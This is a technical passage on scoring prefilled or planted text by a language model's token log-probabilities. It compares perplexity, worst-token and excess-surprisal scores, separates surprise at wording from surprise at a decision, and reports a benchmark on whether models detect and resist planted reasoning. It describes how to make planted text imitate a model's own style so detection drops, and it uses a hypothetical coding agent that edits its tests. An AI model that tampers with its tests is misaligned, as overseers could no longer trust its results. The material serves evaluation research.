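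Prefills are more widely available. Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that accepted them, including two Gemini models. An evaluator can test any other model by sending a reply cut off after "The capital of France is Par" and checking whether the model finishes the word or starts a new sentence.

Evaluators can prefill open-weight models and get exact log-probabilities, on their own machines or on a rented server. For example, Inspect's scorers work with Amazon's SageMaker hosting service if the server runs vLLM.

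### Substitutes and what they lose

If an interface accepts prefills and reports log-probabilities for generated tokens, the evaluator can score the forced text one token at a time. For each token, the evaluator prefills the forced text before it, requests one more token, and looks for the forced token among the 20 most probable. A 300-token text takes 300 requests. If the forced token is not on the list, the evaluator learns only that it is no more probable than the twentieth. This happens at the most surprising tokens, which affect the score most.

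Scoring the text with a related open model needs no special access to the closed one. This works for gross faults such as a hidden tag or garbled text, to which any competent model will assign low probability. But it misses preferences specific to the tested model. An open model that prefers blockbusters would assign high probability to praise of blockbusters, even if the tested model always chooses indie games. Models from one company can also react very differently to the same style. When Wang and colleagues tested planted texts rewritten in capital letters, Gemini 3 Flash flagged them in 55.5% of trials and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in 1.0%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models received different sets of questions and flagging a text is not the same as assigning it low probability. Tokenisers also differ, which makes per-token averages hard to compare between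 models.

The evaluator can also sample many replies from the same starting point and count how many make the same choice as the forced text. The fraction that do is an estimate of p(Z), the probability of the decision. It doesn't measure how likely the wording is, and someone has to judge which replies make the same choice. Sampling also has to start at the beginning of a turn unless the model accepts prefills. Recent Claude models reject temperatures below 1, so for them the estimate applies to temperature 1.

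The main limit is that the evaluator needs many replies to detect a rare decision. If the decision appears in none of N replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ N, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 3,000 replies of 500 tokens cost $60, plus the cost of the input and the reasoning, which can't be turned off. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would cost $60,000 by the same calculation.

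## Combining token log-probabilities into one score

Scoring a forced context gives one log-probability per token, so a 300-token reply gives 300 numbers. To compare contexts, an evaluator has to reduce these numbers to one or a few scores, which always loses some information.

Two invented texts show what information is lost in a single score. Text A has nine tokens with a log-probability of −1 (a probability of 37%) and one with −12 (about six in a million). Text B has ten tokens at −2.1 each (12%). Both total −21. Text A could be the coding agent's plan in its usual phrasing, except for the one word where it proposes to edit the tests. Text B could be a harmless plan that somebody else phrased slightly oddly.

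Write s for the surprisal of a token and n for the number of forced tokens. Five scores need only the list of log-probabilities:

total log-probability = −Σ s

mean surprisal = Σ s ÷ n, and perplexity = exp(mean surprisal)

lowest token = the smallest log-probability in the text

worst window = the highest mean surprisal over any w tokens in a row

share below a cut-off = the number of tokens with a log-probability under c, divided by n

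The last column of the table shows text A with 90 routine tokens added, each with a log-probability of −0.5. These could be a block of standard code after the plan.

| Score | Text A | Text B | A plus 90 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −21 | −21 | −66 |
| Mean surprisal (nats) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Lowest token | −12 | −2.1 | −12 |
| Worst window of five tokens (nats) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
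| Share below −5 | 10% | 0% | 1% |

### Total and mean

The total is the log-probability of the exact string. It works well for comparing two wordings of similar length at the same point in the same conversation. When the lengths differ, it mostly measures length. For example, the 90 routine tokens in A lower its total by 45 nats, although none of them is strange.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but the mean doesn't show which tokens were surprising. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that perplexity depends only on the joint probability of the tokens and the number of tokens. A and B have the same total log-probability and the same length, so their perplexities are equal.

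Predictable text also dilutes the mean. With the standard code attached, A's perplexity falls from 8.2 to 1.9, although A still contains the six-in-a-million word. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with using perplexity to check the fluency of text from models steered towards a topic. Perplexity can be low for trivially predictable text, such as repetitions, and high for fluent text in a complex style. Agent transcripts contain a lot of repetition, including file paths, function names and restated instructions, so a low perplexity over a whole transcript is weak evidence that every step in it was likely.

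### A proof that averaging can hide an error

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves that this dilution can become complete. It uses a copying task in which a model receives a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string.

The proof makes four assumptions. First, the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, with "compact" position embeddings, a class that covers most current methods of encoding token positions. Second, it always outputs its most probable bit. Third, its log-probabilities never fall below a fixed value. Fourth, there is an infinite string whose every prefix the model copies correctly, with at least a fixed margin of confidence at each bit.

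Flipping one bit in a long prefix of that string barely changes the model's predictions. An earlier theorem shows that predictions are almost identical for two inputs that have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. When asked to copy the flipped string, the model therefore writes the original and gets the flipped bit wrong. The correct bit has a low log-probability, but the floor keeps it finite, and dividing by the length shrinks its effect on the score. If its surprisal is 12 nats, it adds 1.2 to the mean surprisal of a 10-bit string and 0.012 to that of a 1,000-bit string. As the strings grow, the perplexity of the flipped string, which the model cannot copy, approaches that of the original, which it can. If the model is certain of every bit in the original, the log-perplexity of both goes to zero.

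Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, by comparing a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability that the model would write the final one fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings got closer. The measurements were noisy because Gemma has many tokens besides 0 and 1 and sometimes predicted an early end to the line or turn, so the researchers drew trend lines through the points.

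The theorem is about copying and doesn't show that chat models assign misleading perplexities to planted plans. But its averaging step also applies to a planted plan with one decisive word, because it requires only a long predictable text with one token of limited surprisal. The final one in the Gemma test corresponds to the word "tests" in text A, which the model would almost never have written.

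The paper also gives a reason not to compare perplexities between models. Perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. The researchers trained a small transformer to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, and saved copies of it during training. On strings much longer than those in training, the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A similar problem arises when an evaluator gives the same forced text to two models. Suppose one model chooses indie games over blockbusters with 99% probability and another with 80%. A forced "blockbusters" has a surprisal of 4.6 nats under the first model and 1.6 under the second, although both prefer indie games.

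### The worst token, the worst window and the share of unlikely tokens

The lowest token log-probability separates A from B and is unaffected by padding, but it gets lower in longer texts, including the model's own. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tokens a model samples has a surprisal above 7 nats. The chance of at least one such token is 1% in a 10-token text, 10% in a 100-token text and 95% in a 3,000-token text. A fixed limit on the lowest log-probability would therefore reject nearly every long reply. Something trivial, such as an unusual surname or a stray piece of markup, can also easily determine the score.

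A sliding window is a compromise between the mean and the single token. With five-token windows, A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.1, but with ten-token windows both score 2.1 again. The window should therefore be about as long as the passage the evaluator is worried about, which might be 10 to 30 tokens for a planted sentence.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use much longer windows, of 2,048 tokens, to pick out the better of many attempts at a maths problem. They argue that an average over a whole chain of reasoning can hide a breakdown at one step. They try scoring each attempt by its worst window, by the mean of the worst tenth of its windows, and by the mean of its last 2,048 tokens. Keeping the tenth of attempts that did best on the second score, then taking a weighted vote, raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on one contest from 69.6% under plain majority voting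 to 79.5%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 90.5%.

The quantity they average, "token confidence", also differs from surprisal. It is the negative mean log-probability of the few most likely tokens at each position. It depends on the model's prediction and not on the token that follows, so a forced token could be very improbable without changing the confidence at its own position. An evaluator who uses their window should average surprisals over it instead.

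*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) found that the worst-window score mostly measures length. Mallappa had a small open reasoning model attempt each of 500 maths problems 16 times. Among attempts at the same problem, the rank correlation between the worst-window score and length was −0.53 on one benchmark and −0.75 on the other. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score distinguished correct from incorrect attempts no better than chance.

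The cause is partly the same as for single tokens, since a longer text has more windows and so more chances of a bad one. Averaging over 2,048 independent values would almost remove this effect, but a model's confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, and averaging over a window doesn't remove slow drift. Mallappa confirmed this within single attempts on the competition problems. When the scored stretch grew from 2,048 tokens to 6,144, the lowest window average fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 after shuffling the tokens to remove the drift. Surprisal may drift less than confidence, but an evaluator should assume that the worst window depends on length until a check shows otherwise.

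Counting the tokens below a cut-off is less sensitive to a single extreme value, because a token at −12 counts no more than one at −6. With a suitable cut-off, the count also detects a text that is slightly off-policy throughout, like B. But the choice of cut-off can reverse the ranking. At a cut-off of −5, 10% of A's tokens and none of B's fall below it, while at −2 the figures are 10% and 100%.

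Some evidence supports using an average and a maximum together. In a study of mismatched training software, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the average divergence does not limit the largest, because a very rare context can have a large divergence and hardly affect the average. When they filtered training texts, a loose limit on either the mean or the maximum alone failed to keep training stable, but the same two limits worked together. They also note that a limit on the maximum rejects long texts more often. Their study only indirectly supports pairing mean surprisal with the lowest token log-probability in an evaluation, because they measured the KL divergence between two versions of a model at each token, and the outcome was stable training.

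### Excess surprisal

None of the scores so far takes account of how much surprise the model expected. Excess surprisal subtracts the entropy H of the model's prediction at that position:

excess = s − H

Suppose the entropy is 2.1 nats at every position in B and 1 nat at every position in A. B's excess is then zero throughout, while A's total excess is 11 nats, all from one token. Subtracting the entropy therefore separates the two texts, even though their log-probabilities have the same total and the same mean.

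For text that the model sampled at temperature 1, the excess averages zero at every step. Fix the tokens so far. The next token v appears with probability p(v), and its surprisal is then −ln p(v), so the average surprisal is

Σ p(v) × [−ln p(v)] = H

which is the definition of entropy. The argument assumes nothing about the language or about how good the model is. In the textbook's example, with an entropy of 1.21 nats, "all" has an excess of −0.39, "the" −0.11, "your" +0.68 and "that" +1.31. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, these add up to zero.

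An excess of 11 nats means little until the evaluator knows how much the total normally varies. The variance of the surprisal at one position is

V = Σ p(v) × [−ln p(v) − H]²

For the four words, V is 0.28, a standard deviation of 0.53 nats. To get the variance for a whole text, take any two positions. By the time the model samples the later token, the earlier excess is a fixed number, and the later excess still averages zero. Their product therefore averages zero too, so the two are uncorrelated and the variances add up. This gives the standardised score:

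z = Σ (s − H) ÷ √(Σ V)

A series like this, in which each term averages zero whatever came before, is called a martingale difference sequence. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses the term for a generalised version of this sum. If the model wrote the text, a central limit theorem for such sequences implies that z approaches a standard normal distribution as the text gets longer.

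The score comes from research on detecting machine-written text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses it with the opposite sign and computes the mean and variance exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive the normal limit for a generalised version and found that it matched well on text from two language models across three datasets.

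If V is 1 at every position in text A, its z is 11 ÷ √10 = 3.5. Adding the 90 routine tokens, each with a surprisal equal to its entropy and a variance of 1, reduces the mean excess tenfold, from 1.1 to 0.11, but reduces z only about threefold, to 11 ÷ √100 = 1.1. Standardising therefore lessens the dilution but doesn't eliminate it, so z doesn't replace the lowest token log-probability. An evaluator also shouldn't use a normal table to interpret a z of 3.5 from ten tokens, because surprisals have a long upper tail and the normal limit is reliable only for longer texts.

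Computing the score requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If an interface lists only the 20 most probable tokens and these cover 98% of the probability, the missing 2% adds between 0.08 and 0.31 nats to the entropy in a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, depending on how it is spread over the remaining tokens. In such cases, *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the full distribution and computes the entropy and variance from the estimate.

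Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove the corresponding result for perplexity, that the mean surprisal of a long text written by a model converges to the model's average entropy along that text. In texts they generated with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the mean surprisal consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy. When they had Llama score a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro, the mean surprisal of each was several standard deviations above the entropy.

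### Foreign text that looks natural

When the text comes from another source q, its average surprisal under the model p at a given position is H(q) + D(q ‖ p). Mean surprisal over the text estimates the average of this sum across positions, but the evaluator wants only the divergence, D(q ‖ p). The average excess also includes more than the divergence, because it equals H(q) + D(q ‖ p) − H(p).

For the writer who used the model's four words with the probabilities reversed, the two entropies cancel, so the excess equals the divergence. The writer who always wrote "all" has an average excess of −0.39 nats, so excess surprisal, like plain surprisal, makes this monotonous text look more natural than the model's own.

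Treating a strongly negative z as a warning helps in this case, because after 25 such tokens the total excess is −9.8 nats and z is −3.7. Mudireddy and colleagues found the same pattern with excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 3.1 8B's surprisal on them was several standard deviations below its entropy because the model had memorised them. Even so, Llama would be unlikely to reproduce a long excerpt. With a 99% chance of matching each token, it would typically depart from the book after about 100 tokens. A forced context that quotes a standard software licence or a well-known test question could produce an equally low score.

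Some foreign texts pass a check for average surprisal that is too high or too low. If a writer uses "the" 87% of the time and "your" 13% of the time, the average surprisal is 1.21 nats, the same as for the model's own text, so the average excess is zero. But the writer never uses the model's most likely word, and the divergence is 0.82 nats per token, the same as for the writer who always wrote "all".

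Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme example, set in a "Kingdom of Bit" whose language has two tokens, 1 and 0. If the model writes each about half the time, both have a surprisal of about 0.69 nats, so a text of only ones scores about the same as the model's own mixture. If the two probabilities differ at all, some transformation of the log-probabilities can expose the difference, and Zhou and colleagues learn one from examples of human writing. To do the same, an evaluator would need a collection of texts from the source that wrote the forced context, not just a single handwritten plan.

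If the source is a model whose log-probabilities are available, the evaluator can estimate the divergence directly. For each token, ln q − ln p averages D(q ‖ p) over the source's text, because the source's entropy drops out. Single values can be negative, which makes short texts noisy. Li and colleagues recommend averaging a different quantity, where ρ = p ÷ q for the token that appeared:

ρ − 1 − ln ρ

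This formula is never negative, and it has the same average as the plain difference as long as the source could have written every token the model could. Many sources don't meet that condition because they sample with a filter that removes unlikely tokens. For the writer who always wrote "all", ρ is 0.44, and the formula gives 0.26 nats, while the true divergence is 0.82. The plain difference is safer with a filtered source.

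### Comparing with the model's own samples

Every score above has a normal range that depends on length, on the position in the conversation and on the sampling settings. The simplest way to find that range is to compute the same score on text the model wrote at the same place:

1. Take the exact string that precedes the forced text and sample, say, 200 continuations with the settings used in the test.
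2. Cut each one to the length of the forced text in tokens, and discard any that end sooner.
3. Score the samples and the forced text with the same software.
4. Count the samples that score at least as high as the forced text, add one, and divide by the number of samples plus one.

If the forced text had come from the model in the same way as the samples, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The result is therefore an ordinary p-value and needs no normal approximation. If none of the 200 samples scores as high as the forced text, the p-value is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Because all the texts have the same length, the method also removes the effect of length on the lowest-token and worst-window scores. For scores such as z, where very low values are suspicious too, the evaluator should check both ends of the ranking.

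This procedure suits prefills. The evaluator should compare a complete reply with other complete replies of similar length, because text cut off midway lacks closing sentences and an end-of-turn token. A replayed conversation needs a fresh set of samples for each of the model's turns, with the earlier messages held fixed.

Matching the length matters for mean surprisal too, even though the mean already divides by length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the entropy of text from two early language models, one of them GPT-2, drifts as the text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token rose as the models wrote, while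 their surprisal on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly.

For these base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, a long human text can therefore have a lower mean surprisal than the model's own writing. An evaluator who compared a 1,000-token planted text with 50-token samples would set the baseline too low. Instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises surprisal on human text, and Cao and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied between model families. An evaluator therefore has to measure the size and even the direction of the difference for a particular chat model. Excess surprisal avoids the drift because it subtracts the entropy along the text being scored, so its average on the model's own text is zero at any length.

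The average excess for the model's own text is zero only if the evaluator scores it at the sampling temperature. Suppose the model samples the four words at a temperature of 0.5, but the evaluator scores them with temperature-1 probabilities. "All" appears 58% of the time, and the average surprisal falls from 1.21 nats to 1.02. The average excess is then −0.19 nats per token, so 100 tokens of the model's own text would have a z of about −3.6 and look off-policy. Converting the log-probabilities, entropies and variances to the sampling temperature fixes this. A mismatch affects the ranking method less, because it also shifts the samples' scores.

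A sensible minimum is to report the standardised excess and the lowest token log-probability, each with its rank among the model's own samples, and to read the text around the lowest-scoring token. None of the scores in the table distinguishes unlikely wording from an unlikely decision. That requires a different calculation.

| Score | Use | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Comparing wordings of similar length at the same point | Falls with every added token, however ordinary |
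| Mean surprisal or perplexity | Judging the overall fit of a text against samples of the same length | Predictable padding hides a rare token, and dull foreign text scores well |
| Lowest token | Finding one word the model would almost never write | Gets lower in longer texts, and a rare name or stray tag can dominate it |
| Worst window | Finding one odd sentence or passage | Depends on text length and window size |
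| Share below a cut-off | Finding text that is mildly foreign throughout | Ignores how extreme a token is, and moving the cut-off can reverse the ranking |
| Standardised excess surprisal | Comparing texts from predictable and open-ended contexts | Can be zero for foreign text, still dilutes with length, and needs the full vocabulary and the right temperature |

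## Separating surprise at the style from surprise at the decision

A model may assign low probability to a forced text that praises blockbuster games because it prefers indie games, or because the evaluator's phrasing is unlike its own. The difference matters because evaluators often plant an unlikely choice deliberately but usually don't intend the unlikely wording.

### Splitting the total

Let d be the decision that a text y expresses, such as favouring blockbusters. Like p(Z) for the tampering plans, p(d | x) is the total probability of all the texts that express the decision. If each text expresses exactly one decision, the probability of writing y is the probability of making the decision times the probability of wording it that way:

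p(y | x) = p(d | x) × p(y | d, x)

Taking negative logarithms gives

total surprisal = −ln p(d | x) − ln p(y | d, x) = decision surprisal + style surprisal

Suppose a model picks indie games in 99% of samples and blockbusters in 1%, and a forced text that picks blockbusters has a log-probability of −60 nats. The decision accounts for −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats of the surprise, and the wording accounts for the other 55.4. The table compares this text with three other invented ones.

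| Forced text | Total (nats) | Decision | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| For blockbusters, in the evaluator's words | 60 | 4.6 | 55.4 |
| For indie games, in the evaluator's words | 55.4 | 0.01 | 55.4 |
| For blockbusters, in the model's own words | 44.6 | 4.6 | 40 |
| For indie games, in pirate dialect | 150 | 0.01 | 150 |

The pirate text has by far the highest total surprisal, although the model would make the same decision. Even a decision the model makes one time in a million adds only 13.8 nats, less than the wording of many ordinary sentences, so the total mostly measures wording.

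The split also distinguishes the two plans from the discussion of scores, each of which totaled 21 nats. If the coding agent plans to tamper with its tests once in 1,000 runs, the decision to tamper accounts for 6.9 of text A's 21 nats. Text B is a harmless plan, so nearly all of its total comes from style.

A large style surprisal is not suspicious in itself, because any decision can be worded in many ways. In the table, even the model's own praise of blockbusters has a style surprisal of 40 nats. The right baseline is the style surprisal of texts in which the model made the same decision unprompted. The evaluator's wording exceeds that baseline by 15.4 nats.

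The result also depends on how the evaluator defines the decision. A reply can open by praising one option and end by choosing the other. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the planted opening praised a weekend in the city. Claude Opus 4.5 continued the praise, then described the pleasures of the countryside and chose that instead. If the forced text is a 25-word opening, the evaluator should label the stance of the first 25 words of each sampled reply, not the reply's final answer. Openings that take no side need a separate label, so that every opening has exactly one label.

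### Wordings that compete for probability

The idea that different wordings of an answer split its probability comes from research on multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" was the only sensible option listed, but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which was not listed. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

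Their correction divides an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral string:

corrected score = ln p(y | question) − ln p(y | neutral string)

This removes much of the penalty for rare wording. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 had to explain why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. They then reversed the sentence, so that GPT-3 scored the same words about the bar closing after each time. Both log-probabilities were about −12, so the original 4-nat difference was due to the wording of the time.

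The corrected score had the best or joint best accuracy on at least 62.5% of the datasets tested at every model size. It did badly on HellaSwag, where many wrong answers are strange whatever the question, because dividing by the neutral probability cancels that strangeness. The correction therefore suits an evaluator comparing decisions, but it would hide the odd wording that a style score is meant to measure.

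For one-line answers, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of each answer's likely wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the competition between wordings as the total probability of all an answer's wordings minus that of the listed one. It points out that unlisted strings cannot change which answer wins if their total probability is smaller than the top answer's lead. The same reasoning bounds the decision surprisal. If the listed wordings total 0.90 for indie games and 0.01 for blockbusters, the other 0.09 could belong to either, so the probability of blockbusters is between 0.01 and 0.10 and its surprisal is between 2.3 and 4.6 nats.

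### Estimating the decision by sampling

There are too many possible 25-word openings to list, so for longer texts the evaluator samples replies and has a person or another model label the decision in each, as with closed models. The decision surprisal is the negative logarithm of the fraction of replies whose decision matches the forced text's. Subtracting it from the total surprisal gives the style surprisal.

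If 10 of 1,000 replies favour blockbusters, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The decision surprisal is then between 4.0 and 5.3 nats, which is precise enough when the style surprisal is around 55 nats. Labelling errors are a bigger danger. A judge that mislabels one indie reply in 100 would double the apparent rate of blockbusters, so someone should read every reply the judge puts in the rare class.

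If the decision never appears, the 3 ÷ N upper limit on its probability gives a lower limit on its surprisal. For example, if there are no blockbusters in 300 replies, the probability is at most about 1%. The decision then accounts for at least 4.6 of the 60 nats, and the style for at most 55.4.

Small samples can show whether a model has a strong default, but not how rare the alternatives are. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) drew 50 replies to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food". In all eight cases, a chat model's replies covered fewer topics than those of its base model. But a topic that never appears in 50 replies could still have a probability of 6% (a surprisal of only 2.8 nats).

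Another method compares the forced text with the samples directly and needs no log-probabilities, so it also works on closed models. In *Information Value*, Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023) note that token probabilities overstate how surprising a text is when it has many equivalent wordings, and that they combine surprise at words, grammar and meaning into one number. They generate up to 100 alternatives and measure the text's distance from them using shared word sequences, shared part-of-speech sequences, and sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers.

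Giulianelli and colleagues tested these distances against human judgements. For telephone conversations, distance in meaning had a correlation of −0.70 with people's ratings of how plausible a next turn was, compared with −0.51 for the best surprisal score. For sentences that repeated machine translation had made clumsy, surprisal did better, at −0.56 compared with −0.23 for the best distance. These results would be expected if surprisal mostly reflects wording. However, the study used small, early models and reported the best of many variants of each measure. Embeddings may also place praise of indie games close to praise of blockbusters, because both are about games, but an evaluator can avoid this problem by labelling the decision.

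### Pairs that differ only in the decision

An evaluator can also write two texts that match in everything except the decision, such as "I'd go with indie games" and "I'd go with blockbuster games". If the wording is equally natural in both, the style surprisals cancel:

ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x) ≈ ln p(d₁ | x) − ln p(d₂ | x)

A difference of 4.6 nats implies odds of about 99 to 1 in favour of indie games. This method takes two scoring passes and no sampling, so it can estimate the odds of decisions too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. It assumes that the styles match, which can be wrong. "Blockbuster" may be a less common word than "indie" in any context, and a model may write longer arguments for its unusual choices. The evaluator can reduce the error by averaging over many pairs of sentences and subtracting the difference measured for the same sentences after a neutral question.

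Linguists use pairs like these to test a model's grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why pairing works in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They write a sentence's probability as a sum over the messages it might convey and over whether the writer made a grammatical error. Two sentences with the same message share that part of the probability, so comparing them shows the effect of the error. If the messages differ, that difference can easily outweigh the effect of grammar. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

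Hu and colleagues' split differs from the one here because their "message" includes the choice between correct wordings. But the cancelling works the same way, and they tested it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two log-probabilities in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. Models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of English pairs. When the sentences were pooled instead of paired, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, whichever score Hu and colleagues used. Pairing therefore helps but doesn't remove all the noise, and a single pair is weak evidence about a decision.

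### Rewriting the text in the model's own style

If two texts express the same decision, the difference between their surprisals comes entirely from style. Suppose a rewrite of the blockbuster text raises its log-probability from −60 to −45. The evaluator knows the rewrite removed 15 nats of style surprisal without estimating how often the model picks blockbusters. Running the test with both versions shows whether those 15 nats affect the behaviour.

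The best source of natural wording is the model's own replies in which it happened to make the rare decision. At a rate of 1%, it takes about 100 samples to find one. Instructing the model to argue for blockbusters takes fewer samples, but the model may write differently when told what to conclude. Giving it some of its ordinary replies to imitate should bring the wording closer to its usual style.

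### Finding the tokens that carry the decision

The split also works token by token. As the model reads the forced text, the probability that the text will turn out to favour blockbusters rises from 1% to 100%. By Bayes' rule, each token's surprisal contains a decision share equal to the rise in the logarithm of that probability:

decision share of token t = ln p(d | x, y₁ … yₜ) − ln p(d | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

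The rest of the token's surprisal comes from style. The decision shares add up to −ln p(d | x), which is 4.6 nats here. To estimate the shares, the evaluator cuts the forced text at several points, samples continuations from each cut, and labels each one. The figures below are invented.

| Forced text so far | Continuations that favour blockbusters | Decision surprisal added (nats) |
|---|---|---|
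| None | 1% | |
| "For a Friday night I'd want something" | 1% | 0 |
| "… something big" | 20% | 3.0 |
| "… something big, so blockbuster" | 100% | 1.6 |

If "Friday" had a surprisal of 6 nats, all 6 would be surprise at the style, because the word leaves the decision as open as before. Most of the surprise at the decision falls on "big", before any game's name appears, so an evaluator who looked only at "blockbuster" would miss it.

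Each cut needs its own samples, so it makes sense to test only the few tokens with the lowest log-probabilities. The method also requires a model that accepts prefills.

### A benchmark that varies both

Wang and colleagues built their preference benchmark to test whether models recognise planted texts, but it also varies the decision and the style of those texts separately. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday tastes, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. GPT-5 also wrote seven paraphrases of each question, with phrases such as "If you had to choose" to discourage hedging. A question counted for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Eight models had enough such questions, from 346 for DeepSeek V3 to 673 for Gemini 3 Flash.

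Seven matching answers show that a model has a preference but give little information about its strength. A model that picked the other option 35% of the time would still give seven matching answers one time in 20, so the filter guarantees only about 1 nat of decision surprisal for any single question.

For each question, the researchers planted a passage of reasoning, the start of a reply, or a whole earlier turn. The text argued either for the option the tested model preferred (same direction) or for the other one (opposite direction). The researchers had the tested model write the original version, then had four other models rephrase it while keeping the position and the arguments. They dropped any planted text whose direction Claude Haiku 4.5 could not identify.

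They then measured resistance, with GPT-5 as the judge. To measure detection, they asked the model about authorship and had it answer without reasoning first. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on opposite-direction texts it had written itself.

| Outcome | Reasoning | Start of reply | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| Detected but went along with the text | 11% | 28% | 4% |
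| Resisted without detecting | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Detected, when the text imitated its usual replies | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Opus resisted 48.6% of the planted reasoning overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more than Opus, at 89% for planted reasoning and 66% for planted starts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never detected anything. False alarms were rare, and the highest rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on reasoning.

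### Style mostly affects detection

Wang and colleagues summarised the effects of direction and authorship as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Below, "direction" compares opposite-direction with same-direction texts, both in the model's own words. "Voice" compares same-direction texts in another model's wording with those in the model's own. The four models that rarely detected anything have no usable detection figures.

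| Model | Detection: direction | Detection: voice | Resistance: direction | Resistance: voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 (not significant) | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | | | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-coder | | | 7.9 | 0.8 |
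| DeepSeek V3 | | | 7.8 | 1.1 |

For the three Claude models, another model's wording raised the odds of detection far more than an unwelcome position did. When the researchers gave each model five of its own ordinary replies as examples before it wrote the planted text, Opus's detection rates fell to the figures in the last row of the earlier table, and Sonnet's fell to 4% for reasoning and 3% for starts of replies. The drop also shows that asking a model to argue for a given position doesn't reproduce its natural style.

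Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit the pattern, because its detection rate changed with direction but not with rephrasing. Its insensitivity to style has limits, though, since it detected 84% of texts in "uwu", a cutesy internet style full of stutters and misspellings. Gemma 3 27B went from detecting almost no ordinary planted texts to detecting 96% of those in "uwu", but DeepSeek V3 reached only 7.5% and Qwen3-coder 4.4%. Such text presumably has very high surprisal under all eight models, so style surprisal alone is unlikely to predict which models will detect it. These extreme styles may also lead a model to role-play, which makes the figures hard to compare with the others.

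Detection also depends heavily on how the model is questioned. Letting Opus reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on tampered and untampered texts, so guessing gives 50%. A question that did not mention prefill attacks gave lower accuracy than the standard question in every condition. A low detection rate may therefore be due only to a poor choice of question.

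Opus's explanations suggest why it disowned planted text, though they may not give the real causes. When it disowned planted starts of replies, it mentioned a mismatch of voice in 77% of cases. When it disowned planted reasoning, it mentioned an unusual structure in 97% of cases, usually the visible thinking tag. But the paper's examples of Opus's untampered replies in that condition contain the same tag, and Opus never disowned its untampered replies.

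### The decision mostly affects resistance

Direction had a large effect on resistance in all eight models, while the effect of voice was small and varied in sign. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions, even Opus's odds ratio of 1.6 for voice fell to about 1.07, indistinguishable from no effect.

Part of the direction effect can occur without the model recognizing that the text was planted, because the model can return to its preferred answer anyway. A model that ignored the planted text and gave its preferred answer 99% of the time would "resist" 99% of opposite-direction texts and 1% of same-direction ones, an odds ratio of about 9,800.

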